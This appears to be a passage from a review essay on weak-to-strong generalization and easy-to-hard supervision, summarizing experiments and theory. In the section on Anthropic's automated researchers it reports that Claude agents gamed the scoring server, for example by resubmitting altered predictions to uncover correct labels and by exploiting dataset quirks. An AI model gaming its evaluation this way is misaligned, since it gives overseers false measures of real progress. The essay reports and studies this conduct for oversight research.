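In the original experiments, the weak supervisor learned from the same kind of data it later labeled. Human supervisors will often have to judge things unlike what they know well. Jeon and colleagues simulated this by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted versions. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. They also tested wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. The average PGR on these three datasets was 1.8%, compared with about 60% on ordinary photographs.

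Results on text held up better. When a supervisor trained on helpfulness preferences labeled harmlessness comparisons, PGR was about 22%, almost the same as the 23% for a supervisor trained on harmlessness data. But the students of the helpfulness-trained supervisor had three times as many training examples, which probably hides some of the damage. On American medical exam questions labeled by a supervisor trained on Indian ones, PGR was about 18%.

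Le and colleagues tested what happens when the student itself meets unfamiliar data after training. They trained it on one preference dataset and tested it on others. The student beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests, by up to 5.8 percentage points. But it fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.0 point on familiar ones. They attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels, because models trained on correct labels had most of the same shortfall.

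They also tried penalizing the student when its internal activity drifted far from the original pretrained model's. On average, students trained this way matched the ceiling on familiar data, and they usually transferred better. This fits the idea that pretraining provides useful concepts which plain fine-tuning on weak labels partly distorts. It gives some support to the benign reading's claim about pretraining, but not to its claim about what happens without deliberate intervention.

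### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a much larger search for ways to steer the student, carried out by nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as autonomous research agents. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two human researchers had reached 23% on this task by tuning earlier methods.

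Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum for findings, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents reached a PGR of 97% after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human result.

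Most of the successful methods relied on knowledge already in the student model. One, with a PGR of 93%, first looked for a direction in the student's internal activity that gave consistent answers when the two replies were swapped. It then trained the student mostly on examples where that direction agreed with the weak label. Finally, it tried many small random changes to the student and repeatedly adjusted it toward those that made its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.

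Another method, EM posterior, reached 78%. It first measured the untrained student's preference between two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of examples and used Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's preference. Where the supervisor seemed unreliable, the combined label depended mostly on the student's preference. The method trained the student on these labels, re-estimated the supervisor's errors using the student's improved answers, and repeated the process.

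Some of the other methods were much simpler. One agent trained the student on the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then continued on all of them at a lower learning rate. This reached 68% without using the student's own predictions. Training on confident labels was one of the four methods the researchers had tuned by hand, so a fairly small change in the training schedule seems to have made a large difference.

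The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the math task, the student had to judge whether answers were correct, and one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the coding task, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and exploited differences in how many correct programs each group contained. Agents could also change a single prediction, resubmit the set and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label for that example. One agent trained with many random seeds, picked the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle.

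The researchers had foreseen none of these exploits. They disqualified the entries they caught and acknowledge that unlimited scoring had "essentially" turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data that developers use to choose between methods. Capping submissions prevented the exploits only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Testing on a different kind of data was not enough either, because some shortcuts in math and coding also worked there.

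Results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 97%. The researchers took two of the agents' methods, retuned their settings and applied them to math and coding. The best method reached 94% on math and 47% on coding, where its score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 75% on math but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

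The researchers then tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes EM posterior as the agents' most effective method, but the full post identifies it as the one that had scored 78%, so nobody has reported a production test of the method that reached 97%. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that letting the base model reason first, instead of only asking it to choose A or B, might have worked better.

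Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. But the experiment does not test weak supervision, because the agents were improving scores on public safety benchmarks. It shows how well AI can find ways to steer a model when there is a good measure to aim at.

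### Search and default generalization

A high PGR reached by searching over methods is evidence that researchers can steer generalization. The evidence about default generalization is the PGR from plain training on weak labels. Plain training was one of the four methods that the human researchers tuned, none of which recovered more than 23% of the gap on the chat task. If the pretrained student had a strong tendency toward the intended rule, recovering the rest of the gap should not have taken 800 hours of research.

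Searching also inflates the best score. Suppose someone tries 100 methods that all have a true PGR of 50%, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 100 will score about 75% on average, although it is no better than the others. This effect makes the 97% on the original task less reliable, but it cannot easily explain the PGR of 94% on math, a task the agents had not used to develop the method.

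The search also depended on correct labels. The student never trained directly on them under the agents' legitimate methods, but the agents kept the methods that scored well against them. For work that nobody can grade, developers would have to find a method on other tasks and hope it carried over, which is roughly what Anthropic tried with Sonnet 4.

These results fit the modest version of the argument fairly well, but they count against the strong version because the outcome varied so much with the method. The same student and supervisor gave PGRs of around 20% or well over 90% depending on how the labels were used, and it took an answer key to tell which methods worked better.

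## What easy-to-hard experiments have found

Supervisors who know their own limits could avoid giving bad labels by labeling only the questions they find easy. This works only to the extent that training on easy questions also improves a model's performance on hard ones. In early experiments, easy examples were often nearly as useful as hard ones. Later tests found that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows, and that results depend heavily on whether "hard" means hard for people or hard for models.

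### Nearly as good as hard data

Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen-72B and a chat version of the largest Llama-2 model. They took questions from four public datasets: ARC (school science), MMLU (high school and college exams), StrategyQA (trivia that takes several steps of reasoning) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

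The researchers measured difficulty by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps, question length, answer length and the kind of thinking required, from simple recall upwards. They also used one model-based measure, for which they trained several weaker models on between 5 and 900 examples and averaged their loss on each question. The measures did not agree strongly with one another, but Llama-2 70B tended to do worse on questions that were harder by these measures.

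They also compared three ways of training. In-context learning puts up to ten solved examples in the prompt. Linear probing leaves the model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its internal activity. QLoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights, which takes less memory than full fine-tuning. The last two methods used 160 examples.

With in-context learning, easy examples gave Llama-2 70B between 70% and 100% of the benefit of hard examples, depending on the measure of difficulty. Results were similar for the other training methods, and this share did not fall as models got larger.

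Easy examples can also be easier to collect and label correctly. MMLU contains twice as many high school questions as college questions, and experts make more than twice as many errors on a set of graduate-level questions as on MMLU's undergraduate ones. Hase and colleagues therefore simulated cases where hard examples cost twice as much to collect or had twice as many wrong labels. In both cases, a model trained on easy examples could do better on college questions than one trained on hard examples.

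### From third grade to college

The widest gap tested was between third-grade science questions and college questions in science and mathematics. Mixtral did almost as well on the college questions when its prompt contained ten third-grade examples as when it contained ten college examples.

With the other two training methods, linear probing and QLoRA, models trained on third-grade questions did worse on the college questions than they had with no training. In one comparison, the share recovered also fell from 74% to 57% once the gap between training and test difficulty was wide enough, and Hase and colleagues conclude that very large gaps could be a problem.

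It is hard to tell how much of this decline comes from difficulty, because the third-grade questions came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU, so subject matter and style changed too. But a supervisor who can label only simple material would face the same combination, since hard questions usually differ from easy ones in these ways as well.

### Why ten easy examples can be enough

The ten third-grade questions contain no college physics, so the knowledge Mixtral used to answer the college questions must have come from its earlier training. This is elicitation, which Hase and colleagues set out to study.

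The scores on hard ARC questions show how little the examples had to add:

| Examples given to the model | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 83.1% |
| Easy | 89.7% |
| Hard | 89.9% |

Easy examples recovered 6.6 of a possible 6.8 points, or 97%. But the model already got 83.1% with no examples, so this was a small improvement to a model that could mostly do the task. The improvement is still useful, since it removes about two-fifths of the model's errors.

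The examples may have helped mainly by showing the model what to do. Without them, a base model might continue an exam question with a student's wrong answer or another question. Ten solved examples make it clear that a correct answer in a particular format should come next. Easy and hard examples convey this equally well, which would explain why they led to almost the same score.

Hase and colleagues argue that the models learned more than the format, partly because examples from ARC also helped on MMLU. This is fairly weak evidence, since both datasets are multiple-choice, but it does show that the examples conveyed something more general than the patterns of one dataset. It is hard to tell from accuracy whether they conveyed "answer multiple-choice questions like this" or something closer to "say what is true", because both would help with college exams.

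### Chess puzzles and language tasks

The chess result was less encouraging. In their experiment with easy puzzles, Burns and colleagues tried rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. They used 50,000 puzzles for each cutoff except the lowest, which had only 25,000 available.

Average accuracy across all test puzzles rose, even for models trained only on the easiest ones. The models also improved on puzzles beyond the training range, often including those rated 1500 or higher. But the average masked a failure on puzzles rated 2000 or more, where the models did no better than with no training, and sometimes slightly worse.

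One possible reason is that the right move in an easy puzzle often looks strong immediately, such as one that wins a piece. A model that learns to prefer such moves will do better on most puzzles and worse on those where the obvious move is a mistake. The ratings are also imperfect because they apply to the puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept the number of training examples constant, labeled every example correctly, and varied only the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, so training only on easy ones lowered accuracy even when all the labels were correct. Large models trained on easy examples often still did well. For smaller models, accuracy began to fall once the examples became too hard for them to fit.

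Raising the cutoff adds hard examples to the easy ones. Because the test questions covered all levels of difficulty, this also made the training data more like the test, so the result doesn't show that hard examples are better than easy ones.

Burns and colleagues got better results when they had GPT-4 estimate difficulty by repeatedly judging which of two questions was easier. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples did very well, and they improved faster with size than students trained on a weak supervisor's labels. However, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier for small models. Burns and colleagues warn that noisy ratings could inflate the results, because hard questions misrated as easy would give the student some training on hard examples.

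### Judging solutions instead of writing them

Most of these tasks require a model to pick an answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a much more demanding task, writing full solutions to competition mathematics problems. The MATH dataset sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. The researchers gave the models solutions only for levels 1 to 3, and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems nobody could label. Their models were Llemma 7B and 34B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics.

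Sun and colleagues first trained models to write solutions. The 34B model solved 32.2% of the test problems after training on easy ones and 35.4% after training on all levels. With a second, lower-quality training set, the difference was less than a percentage point. They suspect that low-quality solutions teach a model only the format of the task, while better ones also teach it how to solve problems. If they are right, easy data should come closest to working as well as hard data when the model learns least from training, which fits the results from ten-example prompts.

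Their main idea was to train a second model, an evaluator, to judge solutions. One type of evaluator predicts whether each step in a solution is correct, and another predicts whether the final answer is. On one of their two training sets, an evaluator trained to do both worked best. They trained evaluators on problems from levels 1 to 3 and used them on every level.

The simplest use of the evaluator is weighted voting. A model writes many solutions to the same problem, the evaluator scores each one, and weighted voting selects the final answer with the highest total score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and two give 15. A simple majority would choose 12, but if the evaluator gives the first three 0.1 each and the other two 0.8 each, the totals are 0.3 for 12 and 1.6 for 15, so weighted voting selects 15.

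With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model and its evaluator reached 52.5%, compared with at most 46.0% for simple majority voting over 256 solutions from a 34B model trained on easy problems. The evaluator's advantage was larger on harder problems. Even a 7B evaluator could improve the answers of a 34B model.

Sun and colleagues start from the observation that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Judging may also carry over to harder problems better than solving does, because a long solution is made of many short steps. A level 5 problem might need an unusual insight, but its solution will still include substitutions, factoring and arithmetic like those in level 2 problems. An evaluator can notice that a step doesn't follow without knowing how to solve the problem.

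Voting can only choose among solutions that the first model has already written, so it does not help with problems where every attempt fails. It should also work less well when the flaws in a piece of work are not visible in any single step. Evaluators also make mistakes. Picking the solution with the highest score worked less well than weighted voting, possibly because, with many solutions to choose from, the evaluator is more likely to have overrated the top one.

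Sun and colleagues found similar benefits for programming. They trained a 34B code model and an evaluator on introductory problems only. The model fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when the evaluator chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the rate rose from 1% to 3%.

### Reinforcement learning with an easy-trained judge

An evaluator can also serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning, which lets a model train on hard problems that have no labels. Sun and colleagues' best 7B model reached 34.0% overall this way, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model, whose developers had trained it on all levels. Breaking the scores down by difficulty makes this less impressive:

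| 7B model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set, easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Same, plus reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Second training set, easy solutions only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Same, plus reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Second training set, solutions for all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

With the first training set, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy by 17.2 points on easy problems and 2.7 points on hard ones. On the 500-problem test, that meant solving about 41 more easy problems and 7 more hard ones. With the second training set, the model solved only about three more hard problems. With another training algorithm, adding the hard problems to the training data lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

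Even training on solutions for every level didn't raise the 7B model's score on hard problems (last row), so most of these problems were probably beyond it in a single attempt, however it was trained. That would explain the small gains. It would also make the experiment weak evidence about whether easy supervision can bring out an ability to solve hard problems, because the model would mostly lack that ability. The voting results are better evidence, since drawing many solutions gives a model more chances to find a correct one.

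The supervision also came partly from AI. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in one training set and ChatGPT wrote most of those in the other, and both were far more capable than the models trained on this data.

### Hard for whom?

The most direct challenge to the early results comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty entirely by how models perform, using public results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question, so that

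P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups. On their difficulty scale, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

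The gains were mostly limited to questions close in difficulty to the training data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on the next-easiest groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the difficulty gap was large enough, models could do worse than without the training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for example, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easiest.

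Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from how the two teams define difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human-based measures of difficulty had little relation to difficulty for models. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, but the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was among the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of dams was among the easiest.

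A set of questions that are hard for people will include many that are easy for models, so good results on such a set are less surprising than they appear. Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how well models generalize across difficulty levels.

But the two definitions of difficulty are useful for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether people can get by with labeling only what they understand needs to measure difficulty for people, because that determines which labels people can provide. If a question is hard for people and easy for the model, they want training to bring out the model's answer. Difficulty for models is more relevant to whether training on easy questions can extend what a model can do. Most models get the questions in the hardest group wrong, so they may have little relevant knowledge for training to bring out.

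Other features of the experiment make the comparison less direct. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which may have brought out much of what a few easy examples would otherwise bring out. On ARC, training on any group produced almost no gain on the others, so there was little gain for easy examples to recover. Fine-tuning can also reduce performance for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Every model did much worse after training on the solutions supplied with MATH, so Kordi and colleagues had to replace these with correct solutions that the models had written.

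This kind of damage might explain why some scores fell below the untrained baseline, but it doesn't easily explain why MMLU-Pro scores fell further as the gap widened. The drop from 74% to 57% in the earlier work and the chess results fit the same pattern, so the decline with a wider gap seems real.

### Evidence in favor of hard data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, studied whether models that can solve a hard problem also solve easier ones. They found that hard data made models more consistent at this than easy data did, whether used for fine-tuning or as examples in a prompt. Kordi and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Ding and colleagues, in which models generalized best when the training and test questions were equally difficult.

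Results from reinforcement learning are similar. According to Kordi and colleagues, Pikus and colleagues found in 2025 that training on the hardest examples produced the largest gains and that easy examples added very little. Pikus and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which a model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens the attempts that score above that problem's average. If every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from it.

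Easy problems may have failed here only because they were too easy to produce a training signal. The method also requires scoring attempts at hard problems, which people who can judge only easy ones can't do. The finding is useful to developers who have an answer key for hard problems, but it is a weak argument against relying on easy labels when there is no alternative.

More worryingly, these results may depend on the data that researchers have used. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests easy-to-hard methods, and methods that use no labels, on datasets with some of the problems that real tasks might have. All the prompting and probing methods it covers did worse when a feature other than truth was highly salient to the model. For instance, if the true statements in the easy set are also the ones most people believe, a model could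 learn to judge statements by their popularity, and it would make no mistakes until it reached a question where most people are wrong.

Some methods also had trouble with unbalanced training data and were often overconfident on questions about what is right or good. Combining several predictors helped against some misleading features but did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealized datasets.

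Together, the experiments suggest that a few easy examples can bring out knowledge a model already has, even on questions that the people who wrote the examples could not have answered. This holds as long as the questions are only moderately harder than the examples and nothing in the examples points to a different rule. There is much less evidence that easy examples give a model abilities it lacked. The ability to judge solutions seems to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them, but the evidence for this comes from mathematics and programming.

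### Labels that are confidently wrong

Easy-to-hard experiments start with questions whose answers are known and select the easy ones. Real supervisors would have to select the questions they feel sure about, and people are sometimes sure of false things. For example, many adults would confidently say that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. They would give this answer every time, along with wrong answers to related questions, and all of these answers would go into the training data as easy examples.

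In their simulations of noisy labels, Hase and colleagues vary how many labels are wrong, but they don't test a consistent mistake that a model could learn as a rule. Burns and colleagues describe weak supervision as closer to concept shift, where the labels follow a somewhat different rule from the intended one, and easy-to-hard training as covariate shift, where only the questions change.

The test questions have the same limitation. The people who wrote the answers to the third-grade questions could also have answered the college questions, or at least looked them up, and the experimenters score the model against answers from similar experts. A model that had learned to predict an exam's answer key would therefore get the same score as one that had learned to say what is true, except on questions where the answer key is wrong. On those questions, the experimenters would mark the truthful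 model down.

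## Why a student can drop its supervisor's errors

A student can become more accurate than its supervisor without any tendency toward honesty or good behavior, as long as the right answers are easier for it to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. Several teams have shown mathematically how this can happen and when the student will keep the errors instead, though mostly for models much simpler than a language model.

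### Random errors average out

Suppose a supervisor estimates house prices with random errors that are unrelated to the houses. If the errors have a standard deviation of $5,000, the average squared error is 25, with prices measured in thousands of dollars. A student fits a formula with 10 adjustable numbers to 1,000 of these estimates. The overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out in the fit, so the student's average squared error will be about 25 × 10/1,000, or 0.25, as long as the formula can express the true prices.

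Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels cancel out too, because the correct rule fits such labels better than any other rule the student could learn.

But weak models don't make mistakes at random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that the input determines the label, so a weak model that gets a question wrong will get it wrong every time. Collecting more labels from that model for the same question would not help.

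Such errors can still look random to a student that relies on different features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a photo. The supervisor uses the car's design, and the student uses the logo. Because the supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy examples, it has picked up some false associations between designs and brands. These are almost unrelated to how the logos look, so the student can average out the resulting errors.

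Dong and colleagues calculate how much of the error remains. Suppose the supervisor relies on 100 independent features and the student on 50, with an overlap of 20, and the student trains on 1,000 labels. If the supervisor's error is 100 units, the student's is about

20 + (50/1,000) × 80 = 24

The student keeps all of the error in the 20 shared features and only a twentieth of the rest. More labels would reduce the 4 units of error from the unshared features but not the 20 units from the shared ones. This calculation assumes that both models can represent the task well, so nearly all of the error comes from noise in the supervisor's training data.

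*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise finds larger gains when the student and supervisor are less similar. But the student's data has to resemble the supervisor's, because the gain can disappear if a minority group makes up different shares of the two datasets.

### Errors inside and outside the student's reach

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of the argument that doesn't require randomness. Let f be the target, meaning the correct answer for every input, and let e be the supervisor's error, so the labels are f + e. We can picture any complete set of answers as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers.

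Fine-tuning can reach only some of these points. If it adjusts a single linear layer on top of fixed features, the points it can reach form a flat surface. Training minimizes the squared difference from the supervisor's labels, so the student ends up at the point on the surface closest to f + e, called its projection onto the surface.

The error e then splits into a part that lies along the surface and a part at right angles to it. The student reproduces the inside part and loses the outside part. By Pythagoras' theorem,

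supervisor's squared error = (inside part)² + (outside part)²

student's squared error = (inside part)² + A

gain = (outside part)² − A

Here A is the squared error the student would have if it trained on correct labels, so it is the error of the strong ceiling. If the student can represent the target exactly, A is 0 and the gain is the square of the outside part. Three equally accurate supervisors can then produce very different students:

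| Inside part | Outside part | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Suppose the student's features include a house's floor area but nothing related to its street number. If the supervisor overprices houses with lucky street numbers, the student can't copy the error, so its prices improve on the supervisor's, but it will learn to overprice large houses if the supervisor does.

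On this account, the student cannot recognize errors. It loses whatever it cannot represent, whether that is an error or part of the correct answer, which is why A counts against the gain.

### A stronger student may copy more

We might expect a stronger model to represent more of everything, including its supervisor's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies an extreme case in which the student is an infinitely wide network and the supervisor is a narrow network of the same type. If the student trains until it fully fits the supervisor's labels, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, including its errors.

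The student does better if training stops early. These networks learn broad patterns quickly and fine detail slowly, so when the target is a broad pattern and most of the supervisor's errors are in the detail, the student learns the target before the errors. At best, its error is the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error of about 0.01, but the student's error would climb back to 0.1 if training continued. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that language models much stronger than their supervisors picked up more of the errors as training went on.

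A student can outperform its supervisor without being a stronger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a student and supervisor that are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule until they fit their data completely. The student can outperform the supervisor if it gets a moderate number of labels. With too few, it learns too little about the target, and with too many, it can reconstruct the supervisor's errors. In between, the shortage of labels can filter out more error than useful information.

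This student has no pretraining or concept of truth, only a training rule that favors small coefficients, so a gain alone does not show a tendency toward the truth. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that adding more of a supervisor's labels eventually removed the gain in trained language models too.

### The misfit result

The best-known theorem in this area comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They define misfit as the student's average squared difference from its supervisor's labels after training, and prove that

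student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on the labels by a larger amount when it fits them less closely. In the table's first row, the misfit is the squared outside part, 16, and the student's error is 25 − 16 = 9.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The task is to predict numbers, and the loss is squared error.
- The set of functions that fine-tuning can reach is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This is true when fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer.
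- Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels over all inputs, not just over a finite sample.
- The student can represent the target exactly.

The theorem holds whatever form the supervisor's errors take. The proof assumes that the student ends up at the point closest to the supervisor's labels in a convex set that contains the target. The lines from that point to the labels and to the target then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the target is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. A second version of the theorem covers finite data and a target the student can only approximate, but it adds error terms.

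Developers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers, so it might let them predict the gain on tasks nobody can grade. Charikar and colleagues tested this on artificial data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, and found that the gain was usually close to the misfit. In one experiment, eight weak models each supervised the same strong model in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The supervisor with the lowest value of error minus misfit produced the best student.

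The simple version of the bound did not hold exactly, though. In all eight cases, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, on errors of a little over 1. On two other molecular datasets, the bound was sometimes negative, which a squared error cannot be. The extra terms for finite data and an imperfectly represented target therefore mattered.

Another of their experiments shows why the fourth assumption matters. When they swapped the models, so that the one with better features supervised the one with worse features, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened in the original arrangement when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A large misfit means that the student and supervisor disagree, but we can't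 call that an improvement without knowing which of them represents the target better.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the misfit result to a loss closer to the one used for language models, with an added assumption about the models' confidence. It also proves that, in classification, the student's gain over its supervisor can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training reduces that disagreement, so a student that fits its labels more closely has less room to improve on them.

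### Similar cases with correct labels

Lang and colleagues explain the gain in classification tasks by how the supervisor labels similar cases. In their main example, a crude rule labels a film review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it uses "horrible" more often, and leaves it unlabeled if the two are equally common. The rule mislabels a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time. But many reviews with almost the same meaning use "horrible" instead, and the rule labels these correctly.

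A student that treats reviews with similar meanings alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting many similar reviews wrong. Ignoring the mistake therefore gives it a lower training loss. The theorem formalizes this using a property called expansion, which roughly means that groups of mislabeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors.

The student's features matter here too. A student that only counts words can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. It then reproduces the rule perfectly and corrects none of its errors. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. On negative reviews that the rule had labeled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive ones, the rule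 was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%.

The theory predicted this difference. The estimated expansion was much higher for negative reviews than for positive ones, and the resulting upper bounds on the student's error were 5% and 37%, respectively. These estimates come from a single small experiment, and the method for finding the worst-case expansion is a heuristic. Still, correctly predicting where a student will fail to improve is stronger evidence for the theory than explaining successes alone.

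The argument also applies to missing labels. Among the reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing. It generalized from labeled reviews to unlabeled ones with similar meanings, which may be part of what happens in easy-to-hard experiments.

### When the student inherits an error

A student is likely to inherit an error if its features can express the error without contradicting many correct labels, and if it trains long enough to learn it. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes recent theory similarly: students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

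Many human mistakes are systematic, such as the belief that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, and these are harder for a student to drop. A supervisor with this belief gives all the similar questions the same wrong label, so the student has no correctly labeled neighbors to learn from. Lang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the supervisor is right more than half the time within each class of cases.

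A model pretrained on human writing has probably also learned to represent common human misconceptions, since it has to predict text by people who hold them. In the projection account, a very capable model may represent the target almost perfectly, which makes A close to 0, but it may also represent human errors almost perfectly, which makes the outside part of the error close to 0. The student would then gain almost nothing if it trained until it fit the labels. Any gain would have to come from the target being more salient than the errors, meaning easier to bring out.

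### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the matter

A developer who trains a student on weak labels can compare those labels with the student's answers. Li and Cai prove that this comparison isn't always enough to tell whether the training helped, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Their proof describes two cases that a developer can't tell apart without the correct answers, although the training helps in only one of them.

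In both worlds, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can represent any combination of u and z but can't represent v. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. In world 1, the correct answer is u/2 + v, and in world 2 it is the exact opposite, −u/2 − v. Because the flips are independent, the average squared error is just the sum of the squared coefficients:

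| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | u/2 + v | −u/2 − v |
| Supervisor's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

The student drops v from its answers in both worlds. This makes it worse in world 1, where v was a correct part of the labels, and better in world 2, where the supervisor had v reversed. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, so a developer who read it as a guaranteed gain would be wrong in world 1.

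The student is a decent model in both worlds, since training on correct labels would give it a squared error of 1, much lower than the supervisor's. When it trains on the supervisor's labels, its PGR measured by squared error is about −44% in world 1 and 29% in world 2. Any method of guessing whether the labels helped, including training many different students and comparing them, will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

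The result depends on the student being unable to represent part of the correct answer. If the developer knows that the student can represent all of it, the gain equals the misfit and is never negative for a student that projects. If the correct answers were u/2 and −u/2, the gain would be 1 in both worlds. Even then, the developer might not be able to tell from unlabeled data which supervisor to trust. In Li and Cai's example, which includes a second supervisor, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in world 1 but 3/8 in world 2, whether or not the student can represent the whole correct answer.

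Some training methods can also lose accuracy on a target the student can represent. Li and Cai describe a learner that halves every label, an exaggerated form of the shrinkage many methods use to avoid overfitting. If the correct answer is 1 and the supervisor labels it 1, the student learns 0.5 and does worse than its supervisor. If the supervisor wrongly labels it 2, the student learns the correct answer, 1.

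### What a few correct labels add

The missing information can be quite small. Let q be the part of the labels that the student dropped. For a student that projects,

gain = average of q² − 2 × average of (f × q)

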